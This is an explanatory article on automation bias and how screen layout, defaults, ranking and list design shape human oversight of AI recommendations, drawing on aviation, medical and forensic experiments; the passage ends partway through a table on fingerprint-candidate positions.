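# Automation bias and visual salience in screens for overseeing AI recommendations

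## How a screen can favour one option before anyone has decided

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since looked for it in medicine, hiring and other work where software proposes an action and a person makes the final decision. On a screen, every recommendation has a position, a size and a colour, and each of these can make it easier to accept than its merits warrant. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. A case study like this can show that the interface plays a part, but measuring how large a part requires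 experiments in which only the screen changes.

### One storm, two screens

Suppose a flight dispatcher, who plans airline flights and follows them from the ground, has an aircraft heading for a line of thunderstorms. An AI system proposes three ways round it.

| Reroute | Extra flying time | Extra fuel | Closest distance to the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 14 minutes | 700 kg | 35 nautical miles |
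| North | 9 minutes | 450 kg | 20 nautical miles |
| South | 22 minutes | 1,100 kg | 60 nautical miles |

One version of her screen lists the reroutes as they appear in this table, in alphabetical order and in the same type, with an unselected button beside each. Even this layout is not perfectly neutral, because alphabetical order still puts one option on top. The other version puts North first, in large letters on a green panel, with its button already selected. Coast and South appear underneath in small grey type. Both screens show the same minutes, kilograms and miles, and nothing on the green one is false. If dispatchers send more aircraft north when they use the green screen, the layout is the reason.

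The green panel has high visual salience, meaning that its size, colour and contrast draw the eye strongly, however good or bad the route inside it is. The filled-in button makes North the default, the option that takes effect if the dispatcher changes nothing. A designer can use either feature without the other, so a small grey line with a filled-in button sets a default without being salient.

Suppose North is a poor choice because the storm is drifting that way, as the newest radar image shows in another window. A dispatcher who follows the recommendation and sends the aircraft north makes a commission error. Or suppose fog is about to close the airport where the flight would divert in an emergency, and the system raises no alert. If the dispatcher misses the fog because no alert came, she makes an omission error. Complacency, a closely related idea, means checking an automated system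 too little, usually because it has worked well so far.

### The early experiments

Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, developed the idea of automation bias with their colleagues in the 1990s. They defined it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about automated advice in hiring, still uses that definition word for word. The definition is about what people stop doing, so someone who checks the evidence and then agrees with the machine has not shown automation bias, even if both turn out to be wrong.

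Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes 80 undergraduates using a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, press a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and press other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel in the top left of the screen that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail, but said that the gauges and map never did.

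The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students who never had it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these six wrong directives on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

People can leave work to a system even if they have a modest opinion of it. Blind faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain the students' errors, because they, if anything, underestimated it. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds (the correlations were 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, among 39 people).

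The aid also raised average performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But it caused mistakes that hardly anyone made without it, and an evaluator who saw only the averages would have recommended buying it.

The figures call for some caution because the participants were students doing a laboratory task. The count of commission errors also has no comparison group, since students without the aid had no directives to follow. The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the six silent events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six implies about 59%. The gap between the two groups is wide enough that this discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

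In a second simulator experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid. In training, some were told that they must verify each directive, and others were taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The on-screen prompt, which was very similar to a "please check before accepting" message beneath the green panel, had no measurable effect. Neither did working in pairs or being told to verify. Students who were taught about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

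### Equal prominence

The simulator could not show why the students followed bad directives. They may have read the gauge but discounted it because the computer's directive contradicted it, or they may never have looked at it. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave people both sources of information at once, in writing, without the simulator.

Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The flight computer flashes a message that engine 1 is on fire and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges indicate that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made this choice 18 times, with the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varying from 50% to 90% and the nearest airport either close or far away. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, so a general preference for the computer would have raised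 the average above zero. The average was 0.01, and where the reliabilities differed, most students followed the more reliable source. A version about a car with an on-board computer, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01.

Skitka took this as evidence that people make commission errors because they stop searching too early. For screen designers, it is the most suggestive result in the series, since the bias disappeared once the contradicting evidence was as prominent as the recommendation. But the scenarios made other changes at the same time. They stated the reliability of each source as a number, gave the students no joystick to attend to, and included a check that everyone had understood what each source recommended. Any of these changes might have removed the bias even without equal prominence. The averages also hide differences between students. In the engine study, the scores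 formed two clusters, as one group leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a more general model, centred on attention, that covers both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had until then mostly treated as separate problems. In the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. The model applies roughly as follows to the dispatcher, who has other flights to follow and a telephone that keeps ringing. Her attention goes to whatever still seems to need it, and a green panel with a filled-in button looks finished, so she is less likely to check it. This can happen even if she doesn't think highly of the AI, which fits what Skitka's students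 reported about their aid.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that researchers still disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are the same thing. They add that part of the bias seems to arise in the decision itself, because people save effort when they judge as well as when they look, and favour information that confirms what they already believe. A dispatcher can therefore read every figure on her screen and still favour the option in the green panel.

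### What a layout can change

When the green screen appears, the dispatcher may look at less of the evidence before she sends a route. The panel catches her eye, nine minutes sounds good, and she never reaches the line that gives South 60 miles of clearance, let alone the radar image in the other window. Even if she weighs the rest carefully, evidence she hasn't seen can't influence her choice.

Suppose instead that she reads everything, including the radar. The layout can still lead her to demand less evidence before saying yes, even though she has the same information as in the plain table. She takes the green panel as a sign that someone has already vetted North, so an ambiguous radar echo that would have stopped her at the plain table now seems tolerable.

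The screen can also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. Choosing North takes one click. Choosing South takes one click to clear the default and another to select the route, and perhaps a typed reason if the airline requires one for every override (a decision by the reviewer that departs from the system's recommendation). Late in a busy shift, she may believe that South is slightly better and send North anyway. Her judgement of the routes is sound, but the form makes it harder to act on.

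These differences matter because a fix for one problem may not help with another. Putting the radar image beside the routes helps a dispatcher who wasn't looking at it, but not one who has already chosen South and is put off by the extra steps. Making every route selectable with one click helps the second dispatcher but not the first.

### Separating judgement from readiness to agree

Signal detection theory is a set of methods for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they answer yes. To apply it, treat the route that the AI ranks highest as its recommendation, whether or not the screen marks it, and say that the dispatcher accepts the recommendation when she sends that route. Accepting a right recommendation is a hit. Accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. H is the share of right recommendations that she accepts, and F is the share of wrong recommendations that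 she accepts. From these come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes about 0.84, and 0.20 becomes about −0.84.

The model behind the formulas assumes that each recommendation gives the dispatcher some impression of how good it is. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, and those of right and wrong recommendations form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the peaks, d′, is her sensitivity, or how well she tells right recommendations from wrong ones. If d′ is zero, she can't tell them apart. She accepts every recommendation whose impression falls above a certain point on the scale. That point, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is her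 decision threshold, c. It is negative if she accepts on weak evidence and positive if she wants strong evidence.

Suppose she faces 200 storms with each screen, and the recommendation is right in 100 and wrong in 100. These numbers are invented.

| | Plain table | Green panel |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (H) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (F) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
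| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Decision threshold (c) | 0 | −0.33 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 79% |

Her accuracy has barely changed. Her sensitivity stays near 1.7, so she can tell a sound route from a bad one about as well as before. But she now accepts 30 bad routes instead of 20. She also accepts eight more good routes, which nearly offsets the ten extra bad ones, so an evaluator who counted only correct decisions would report that the colour makes no difference.

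How often the system is right also matters. If it is right nine times in ten and H and F stay the same, accuracy rises from 80% with the plain table to about 86% with the green panel. By that measure the green panel is an improvement, and it makes sense to require less evidence before accepting a recommendation from a source that is usually right. But the panel is just as green when the recommendation is wrong, and the dispatcher still accepts 30% of bad routes instead of 20%. Somebody who wanted a livelier screen has changed how many bad routes are accepted, probably without realising they were making that decision. Because such shifts are easy to miss in ordinary use, experimenters have looked for hidden changes of threshold. For the same reason, layout bears on meaningful human control, the requirement that people have the information, time, ability and authority to determine what an automated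 system's output leads to.

The measures have limits that matter particularly for screens. A dispatcher who needs less evidence to accept a recommendation and one who wants to avoid the override form will both accept more recommendations, right or wrong, so c falls in both cases. Looking at less evidence tends to reduce d′, but if the dispatcher accepts by default when she hasn't checked, c falls too. A fall in c therefore shows that something on the screen makes people more likely to accept, but finding the cause takes a further test. When there are three routes, the formulas also count rejecting a wrong recommendation as a correct decision, even if the dispatcher then picks the worse of the two remaining routes.

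### How common the bias is, and when it appears

No single rate describes automation bias. In Skitka's two simulator experiments, people followed 65% and 54% of wrong directives. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the automated readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10% of cases. These figures can't sensibly be averaged because they come from different tasks with different consequences.

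Automation bias can appear even when a person has only one task. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review, found it in single tasks as well as in the multitasking that researchers who study people and machines commonly thought it needed, as in Skitka's simulator. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking the automation was complicated. The review searched the literature from 1983 to 2015 and kept 40 of the 890 papers it found, only six of them from health care. By that standard, the dispatcher is at risk even on a quiet night with one aircraft, because to verify a reroute she has to combine a moving storm with fuel, timing and traffic, which is far harder than glancing at a gauge.

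The review can't show how often the bias occurs, because it included only studies in which people made errors while using automation. Few of those studies tested statistically whether people made more errors with the automation than a control group made without it. This is a serious gap because people also make mistakes unaided, and a study without that comparison can't show which mistakes the automation caused.

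Lyell and Coiera suspected that mental load was the underlying cause and suggested that designers try to reduce it. An experiment with prescribing software suggests this may not be enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants missed prescribing mistakes the software did not flag (omission errors) and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Contrary to the experimenters' expectations, neither greater task complexity nor interruptions affected these errors. Participants who made omission errors experienced a lower mental load than those who made none. They may have found the work easy because they had stopped checking. If so, designers can't conclude that users are in control because they find a screen easy to use.

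Romeo and Conti reviewed studies closer to current AI, covering 35 experiments from 2015 to April 2025 with 19,774 participants. They found that professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort needed for verification all influence automation bias, and concluded that getting people to engage with the evidence is more promising than explanations alone. They searched for papers on automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, so we can't take a general rate from their review either. The evidence on language models is newer and more limited. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 article, cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, including when the model was wrong. The article doesn't report the size of the effect.

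People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Romeo and Conti treat over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite forms of badly calibrated trust, and call the tendency to reject advice algorithmic aversion. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts dramatically reduced errors, a benefit that a clinician who had learned to dismiss alerts would have lost. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid worked properly on 88 events. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 83 of them, compared with 72 for students without it.

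A designer who worries about the green panel could easily produce this failure by printing the AI's recommendation in pale grey, adding a warning that it may contain mistakes, and requiring a written justification from anyone who accepts it. Suppose the dispatcher now accepts only 70 of 100 right recommendations and 12 of 100 wrong ones. Her d′ is still 1.70, but her c has moved to +0.33, and her accuracy is 79%, the same as with the green panel. Compared with the plain table, the dispatcher sends eight fewer bad routes and turns down ten more good ones. The airline has to decide how bad it is to fly too close to a storm, compared with burning another 650 kg of fuel for no reason, before it can say which of the two screens is worse or where the threshold ought to be.

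## Deciding whether the system should name a winner

Both versions of the dispatcher's screen offer three finished reroutes, so a designer has already decided that the system should propose routes. The screen could instead have shown her only the storm, its drift, the winds and the fuel on board, and left her to draw a route herself. It could also have shown only a single line, "Send via North".

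A status display shows the situation and leaves the choice of action to the person. A recommendation display names the action the system favours. A candidate list falls between the two and shows possible matches or options, usually ranked. Researchers describe the same range by the stages of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*).

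Naming a winner is attractive because a hurried or inexperienced person will usually do better by following a system that is usually right. Any harm will show up when the system is wrong, so the useful experiments are those that gave people fallible aids and reported results separately for right and wrong advice.

### Status displays and wrong advice

Crocoll and Coury compared status information with recommendations in 1990, using an aircraft identification task in which people received one, the other or both. Correct advice helped in every form. Wrong advice did more damage as a recommendation than as status information. A plausible reason is that a person with status information still has to work out what to do, and may come across contradicting evidence while doing so.

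In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested two aids for pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane require different responses, and pilots have little time to work out which it is. One aid showed where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, when the aids were accurate, both considerably increased the number of correct responses compared with flying without one. When the aids were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, mostly because they followed the aid even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that it was wrong. The difference in performance between accurate and inaccurate advice was larger with the aid that recommended a response.

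Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 with a military command task. They compared an aid that only organised information with aids that offered a full list of options, a short list or a single best option. All of the aids improved decisions when they were accurate. When an aid was wrong, people decided less accurately than they did unaided, and the loss was largest when the aid named a single best option.

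These results favour status displays when the aid is likely to be wrong, but a status display can also mislead. "Tailplane icing" is a machine's conclusion from sensor readings, and a pilot who believes it has little left to decide. The dispatcher would be in much the same position if her screen showed "storm moving south-east" while the storm was drifting north.

At least one experiment suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues, whose 2002 study Manzey and colleagues also summarise, compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the more automated aid spent longer checking its diagnoses. However, this may be because they had a fixed interval in which to veto a repair, which put the two groups under different time pressure.

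### How a suggestion changed the search

The most detailed account of how a suggestion affects a person's thinking comes from a task very close to the dispatcher's. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a prototype planner with a weather map and asked them to reroute flights around storms. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten had to sketch every route by clicking on navigation points, while the computer filled in fuel, arrival time and altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also put a suggested route on the map as soon as it detected a problem. All 30 had the same weather data and thought aloud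 as they worked through the same four cases.

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. Nine of the ten who received automatic suggestions took the computer's route, as did nine of the ten who could request a suggestion. Only two of the ten who sketched chose it, while six flew further north, leaving more room between the aircraft and the storm. This difference was statistically significant. Six of the sketchers also worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups.

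The pilots' spoken comments suggest why. A pilot who sketches a route has to choose it one leg at a time. At one navigation point, the sketchers had to decide whether to turn back towards the destination or continue along the storm, so they zoomed in, saw how close the shorter leg would pass to the forecast storm, and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a finished route looked at it only on the national map, where it cleared the storm. Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for this, because a designer can't tell from it what to change. In their account, the sketching tool led pilots to zoom in to the only map view that showed the danger.

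The suggestion helped in the second case. There were tailwinds north of the storm and headwinds to the south, although the storm looked smaller on the southern side. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten had never opened the wind display, which shows that people can overlook data when a screen only displays it. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for one.

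For the third case, the experimenters chose weather that the computer would handle badly because it treated forecasts as certain. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it suggested an eastern route that passed between two severe storm cells. Four of the ten pilots who received suggestions automatically accepted this route, as did three of the ten who could request one. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes also chose it, without a suggestion from the computer.

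This figure tends to get repeated. An earlier NASA version of the study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states in its abstract that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The difference was between four pilots and one, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30, so a gap this large would occur fairly often by chance even if the design made no difference. The evidence that suggestions narrowed the search in the first case is much stronger.

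The third case is still useful because it shows how the pilots went wrong despite looking at alternatives. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them drew a western route, rejected it only because it met moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, and went back to the computer's route by default, without examining it as strictly. One pilot who did this later said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route. Asking people to consider an alternative before they accept a suggestion may therefore achieve little if they hold the alternative to a stricter standard.

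The sketchers also had trouble in this case. One planned a detour so far east that it burned 24% more fuel than the sensible western route.

The fourth case had no clearly right answer. Going north of an isolated storm saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but the storm was moving north. Half the pilots in each group without automatic suggestions went north, as did seven of the ten who had them. That difference is too small to prove that the suggestions affected the choice. Better forecasts wouldn't settle cases like this, because naming a winner requires deciding how much fuel a margin of safety is worth.

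*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion report, describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* and concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can influence how they assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. If so, a dispatcher who sees "North" first may also assess the storm differently.

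### A diagnosis is also a recommendation

Manzey and colleagues expected people to follow an aid's mistakes more often when the aid did more of the work. They trained 56 engineering students, in four groups of 14, to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves jammed or leaked and sensors failed. The first group diagnosed and managed the faults unaided. The second received an automatic diagnosis, and the third received a diagnosis and a list of actions. For the fourth, the aid carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. The experimenters had told the students that the aid wasn't perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

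While the aids were right, students who had one diagnosed nearly 100% of the faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. Students with the most automated aid were the fastest, taking 20.9 seconds to identify a fault, compared with about 28 seconds for the other aided groups. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. It misled six of the 14 students who had only a diagnosis (42.9%), seven of the 14 who also had a list of actions (50%), and five of the 14 whose aid acted for them (35.7%). These differences were not significant. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

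Every one of these aids, even the least automated, named a single diagnosis from nine possible faults. The experiment compared how much help the aids gave after the diagnosis, and none of them simply showed the evidence in a more readable form, so the result doesn't establish that the degree of automation is unimportant. The more useful result for a designer is that removing the action button from an aid gives little protection if the aid still displays a diagnosis.

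Checking did not protect everyone either. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An audit log of the dispatcher's clicks would record that she had opened the radar image, but not whether she had taken it in.

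### Equal accuracy and a lower threshold

The older experiments mostly counted right and wrong decisions, but a design can change how people decide without changing that count. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used the signal detection measures d′ and c to look for such changes. Their 290 participants, recruited online in the UK, judged whether a given theme connected some of the words in a set of 16. The puzzles contained red herrings. Each person did ten trials with feedback and ten without. The AI's output, which GPT-4 had produced in advance, was right 70% of the time.

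Participants worked with one of five designs. The table gives the change in decision threshold relative to people who had no AI.

| Design | Change in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the designs. All the designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold, and the drop was largest when an explanation was added.

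Benk and Miller favour the hypothesis-driven design instead. The system gives people tools to examine the evidence, its ambiguities and other ways of interpreting it, without recommending an answer. The dispatcher might select South on her screen and see the evidence for it (60 miles of clearance) and against it (1,100 kg of fuel), then do the same for North and find the storm's drift listed among the objections. The AI still does a good deal of work, but she decides which idea to test next.

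Participants took longer with the hypothesis-driven design, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds with the plain recommendation. Participants who had the exploration tools as well as a recommendation lowered their thresholds about as much as those who had the recommendation alone.

The threshold, c, means something different here than in the dispatcher example, where it described how readily the dispatcher accepted the AI's recommendation. Here a hit means finding a theme that is really there, whatever the AI advised, so a lower c means that people announce a theme on weaker evidence. If the AI's mistakes leaned towards seeing themes that weren't there, people who followed it would show a lower c for that reason alone, and the paper gives no breakdown of the AI's errors that would rule this out. Participants were also very cautious to begin with. The model's baseline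 c was 1.16, so even after a drop of 0.34 they still required more evidence than a neutral judge would. Whether the drop is harmful depends on how serious a false theme is compared with a missed one, and in a word puzzle neither has any consequences.

The evidence for the hypothesis-driven design is also less certain than the table may suggest. Its estimate of −0.09 is about as far from the plain recommendation's −0.19 as from zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. In these data, the design differs clearly from recommendations with explanations but much less clearly from plain ones. Each person's d′ and c are rough estimates because each phase had only ten trials, so real differences in sensitivity could have gone undetected.

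Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. These "experts" were members of the public, however, so we can't infer much from this about someone who has dispatched aircraft for twenty years. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between their pilots' performance and the type or amount of their flying experience. This suggests that experience is not a reliable safeguard, although even their least experienced participant was a working airline pilot.

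### When naming a winner pays

None of this shows that a system should never recommend anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dispatchers choose the best route 80% of the time from a status display. With a recommendation display, they choose it 92% of the time when the system is right and 55% of the time when it is wrong. Naming a winner gains 12 percentage points in the good cases and loses 25 in the bad ones. If the system is right in a share p of all cases, the average change is

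change = 12p − 25(1 − p)

The recommendation has no net effect on the share of correct choices when p is 25/37, or about 68%. Below that, the airline does better without it. When p is 90%, the recommendation raises the share of correct choices from 80% to 88.3%.

The calculation so far weights all errors equally, but wrong advice may send aircraft too close to storms, while correct advice may mostly prevent wasteful detours. If each extra error caused by wrong advice is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the 25 in the formula becomes 250.

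| System is right | Change in correct choices (points) | Change if errors from wrong advice count ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.8 | −92.8 |
| 80% | +4.6 | −40.4 |
| 90% | +8.3 | −14.2 |
| 96% | +10.5 | +1.5 |
| 99% | +11.6 | +9.4 |

At 90% accuracy, naming a winner now does more harm than good, because the break-even accuracy has risen from 68% to about 95%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, naming a winner helps overall only if an error caused by wrong advice is less than about 4.3 times as serious as an ordinary error. An airline should debate that ratio before buying a system, because a vendor who quotes only the system's accuracy leaves it out.

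The results of Manzey and colleagues allow a rough version of the same calculation with real people. When their aids were right, they raised correct diagnoses from about 91% to nearly 100%. On the one fault the aids got wrong, 93% of unaided students succeeded, while 57% of aided students avoided the error. The aids therefore added about 9 points when right and took away about 36 when wrong, so they would break even at an accuracy of about 80% if all errors were equally serious. Because the loss rests on a single fault, this figure illustrates the method but is too uncertain to use as a design threshold.

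A system can be reliable on average but unreliable in the cases that matter most. The computer in the pilot study gave reasonable routes in three of the four cases. It gave a poor one for the flight to San Antonio, where the weather was volatile and the computer treated the forecast as certain. Suppose the dispatcher's system is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when a storm is changing quickly. By the formula, its recommendation then causes a loss of 2.8 points on the storms where an error is most dangerous. The designer could have the system name a winner for stable storms and switch to a status display for volatile ones. Layton and colleagues propose something similar, either an alert when a suggested route passes too close to a developing problem or a rule that keeps such a route off the screen. Either measure depends on the system detecting when it is unreliable,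 and they did not test whether it could.

The 12 and the 25 can also change while the display stays the same. As a system improves, people have less reason to check it, so the loss from each remaining error may grow. An airline that measured both numbers when the system was right 80% of the time would have to measure them again once it was right 95% of the time.

### How many options to show

A short list of options seems a natural compromise between a blank map and a single recommendation. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could display the best route on each side of the storm together. They thought that pilots who had to choose between the routes would be more likely to look at the weather and ask which route would be safer if the forecast was wrong. They called this speculation and cautioned that people may fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one, or fail to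 notice that a listed route is poor. The results of Rovira and her co-authors lend the idea some support, since recommending a single option did the most harm when the recommendation was wrong.

A longer list is more likely to contain the best option but is harder to use. With three reroutes the dispatcher has three pairs to compare, and with ten she has 45. The pilots in the third case were already rejecting routes on a single criterion when they had only a few in view, and a list of ten gives people more reason to do so. Suppose a list of one contains the best route 75% of the time, a list of three 90% and a list of eight 95%. Suppose also that the dispatcher picks the best route, if it is there, 95% of the time from one, 85% from three and 75% from eight. She then ends up with the best route in about 71%, 77% and 71% of cases. These invented figures show why adding options can stop helping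 well before the list is complete. The right length for a real screen depends on how quickly each rate changes as the list grows.

How much the options differ may matter more than how many there are. Three routes that all pass north of the storm with slightly different turning points give the dispatcher very little choice. Offering one good route on each side of the storm gives her a reason to look at the storm itself.

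Leaving an option out also steers the dispatcher's choice, even without colour or ranking. If Coast disappears from her table, she has to choose between nine extra minutes and 22, and North looks like the only reasonable answer. Coast would have given her 35 miles of clearance for 14 extra minutes. A list of three reroutes also leaves out holding the aircraft or landing it somewhere else, so a dispatcher in a hurry may not think of either.

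Designers often use filters that unintentionally leave out options. In the third case of the pilot study, the computer searched by default for routes with no turbulence and no precipitation, and found only the dangerous eastern route. When a pilot relaxed the limits to light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer proposed the western one. The default seemed cautious, but it had removed the better route before the pilot saw any options. A candidate list should therefore show the rule that produced it next to the options, with a control for relaxing that rule. It should also let people add their own option or reject the whole list. Pilots with the automatic suggestion could do all of this, and six of the ten ended up on a route other than the one the computer had proposed. The dispatcher could not have chosen another route on a screen with three buttons and no map.

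## Choosing the order of the options

In a list of three reroutes, one has to be on top. A position effect is the change in how often people choose an option when only its place in a list or on a screen changes. If dispatchers send more aircraft north when North is on the top line of the table than when it is on the bottom line, and nothing else has changed, the difference is a position effect.

People tend to look at the first option first and spend the most time on it. Many stop once they find something acceptable, so they may never read the last option. People who have used search engines also expect a computer to put its best answer at the top. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) found that the top left of the page still drew the most attention on search pages with AI-generated summaries.

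### Separating place from merit

A good ranking puts better options nearer the top, so people would choose the top options more often even if position had no effect. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on a platform for short-term jobs, reports that users were about 10 percentage points less likely to favourite a recommendation in 16th place than one in first. But the order within each list wasn't random, so some of that drop may reflect worse matches further down. The paper therefore treats the figure as descriptive.

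Such numbers are easy to misread when the correct answer is always in the same position. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered multiple-choice questions from several datasets. In one of them, a set of hard science questions called GPQA Diamond, the correct answer was always the first option. People chose it 38.2% of the time, which is therefore also the share of correct answers. The paper treats the excess over the 25% expected by chance with four options as positional bias, but people who knew the answer also chose the first option. On the other datasets, where the order was random, people chose the first option only 20.9% of the time, which is below chance, so these data show no general preference for it.

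To measure the pull of place, an experimenter has to move the same option around. Expedia, the travel-booking site, ran a field experiment that did this with its rankings. Ursu, in *The Power of Rankings*, used the data and found that rank affected which offers people looked into. Once they had looked into an offer, its rank had no direct effect on whether they bought it. Her result suggests treating a choice as two steps:

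share who choose an option = share who inspect it × share of those inspecting it who choose it

Suppose the dispatcher reads the first route listed in 98% of storms but the third in only 70%, and picks the South route half the time when she reads about it. She then sends 49% of aircraft south when South is listed first and 35% when it is third. Her opinion of South is the same in both cases, so a warning about bias would not address the problem, which is that she sometimes doesn't read the third route.

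An eye-tracking experiment found a similar split. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski gave 25 people search tasks with results in a manipulated order. They were repeating a 2007 study in which students had trusted Google's ranking more than their own judgement of relevance. In the repeat, a result's position affected where people looked more than its relevance did, but relevance mattered more for what they clicked. Samples this small can't show whether people have come to rely less on Google's ranking since 2007.

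The largest of these studies, *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018), analysed ten million recommendations of related articles, some of them in shuffled order. It found that users clicked the top places more often, regardless of how relevant the articles were. The disagreement between the studies may be smaller than it looks, because a click in a digital library only opens an article for inspection, while a booking commits the user to spending money.

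### The fingerprint experiments

If an option's position mostly affects whether people inspect it, position should matter much less to people who must inspect every option. Fingerprint examiners provide a test of this. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares a mark from a crime scene with a database of stored prints and returns a list of candidates, with the most similar print first. An examiner then decides whether any candidate matches the mark.

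In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) put manipulated lists into the ordinary work of 23 qualified examiners, who didn't know they were in a study. In the first of three experiments, each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20, for a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons.

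About half of the lists contained the true match. The experimenters placed it at the top, near the top (second or third), low down (eighth or fifteenth) or at the bottom, and varied the position of the same pair of prints between examiners. For every candidate, the examiner had to record an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Excluding the true match or calling it inconclusive counted as a miss. The number of lists in each row below is calculated from the reported percentages.

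| Place of the true match | Lists | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 920 | 26.2% |
| High | 304 | 28.3% |
| Low | 304 | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 304 | 26.3% |

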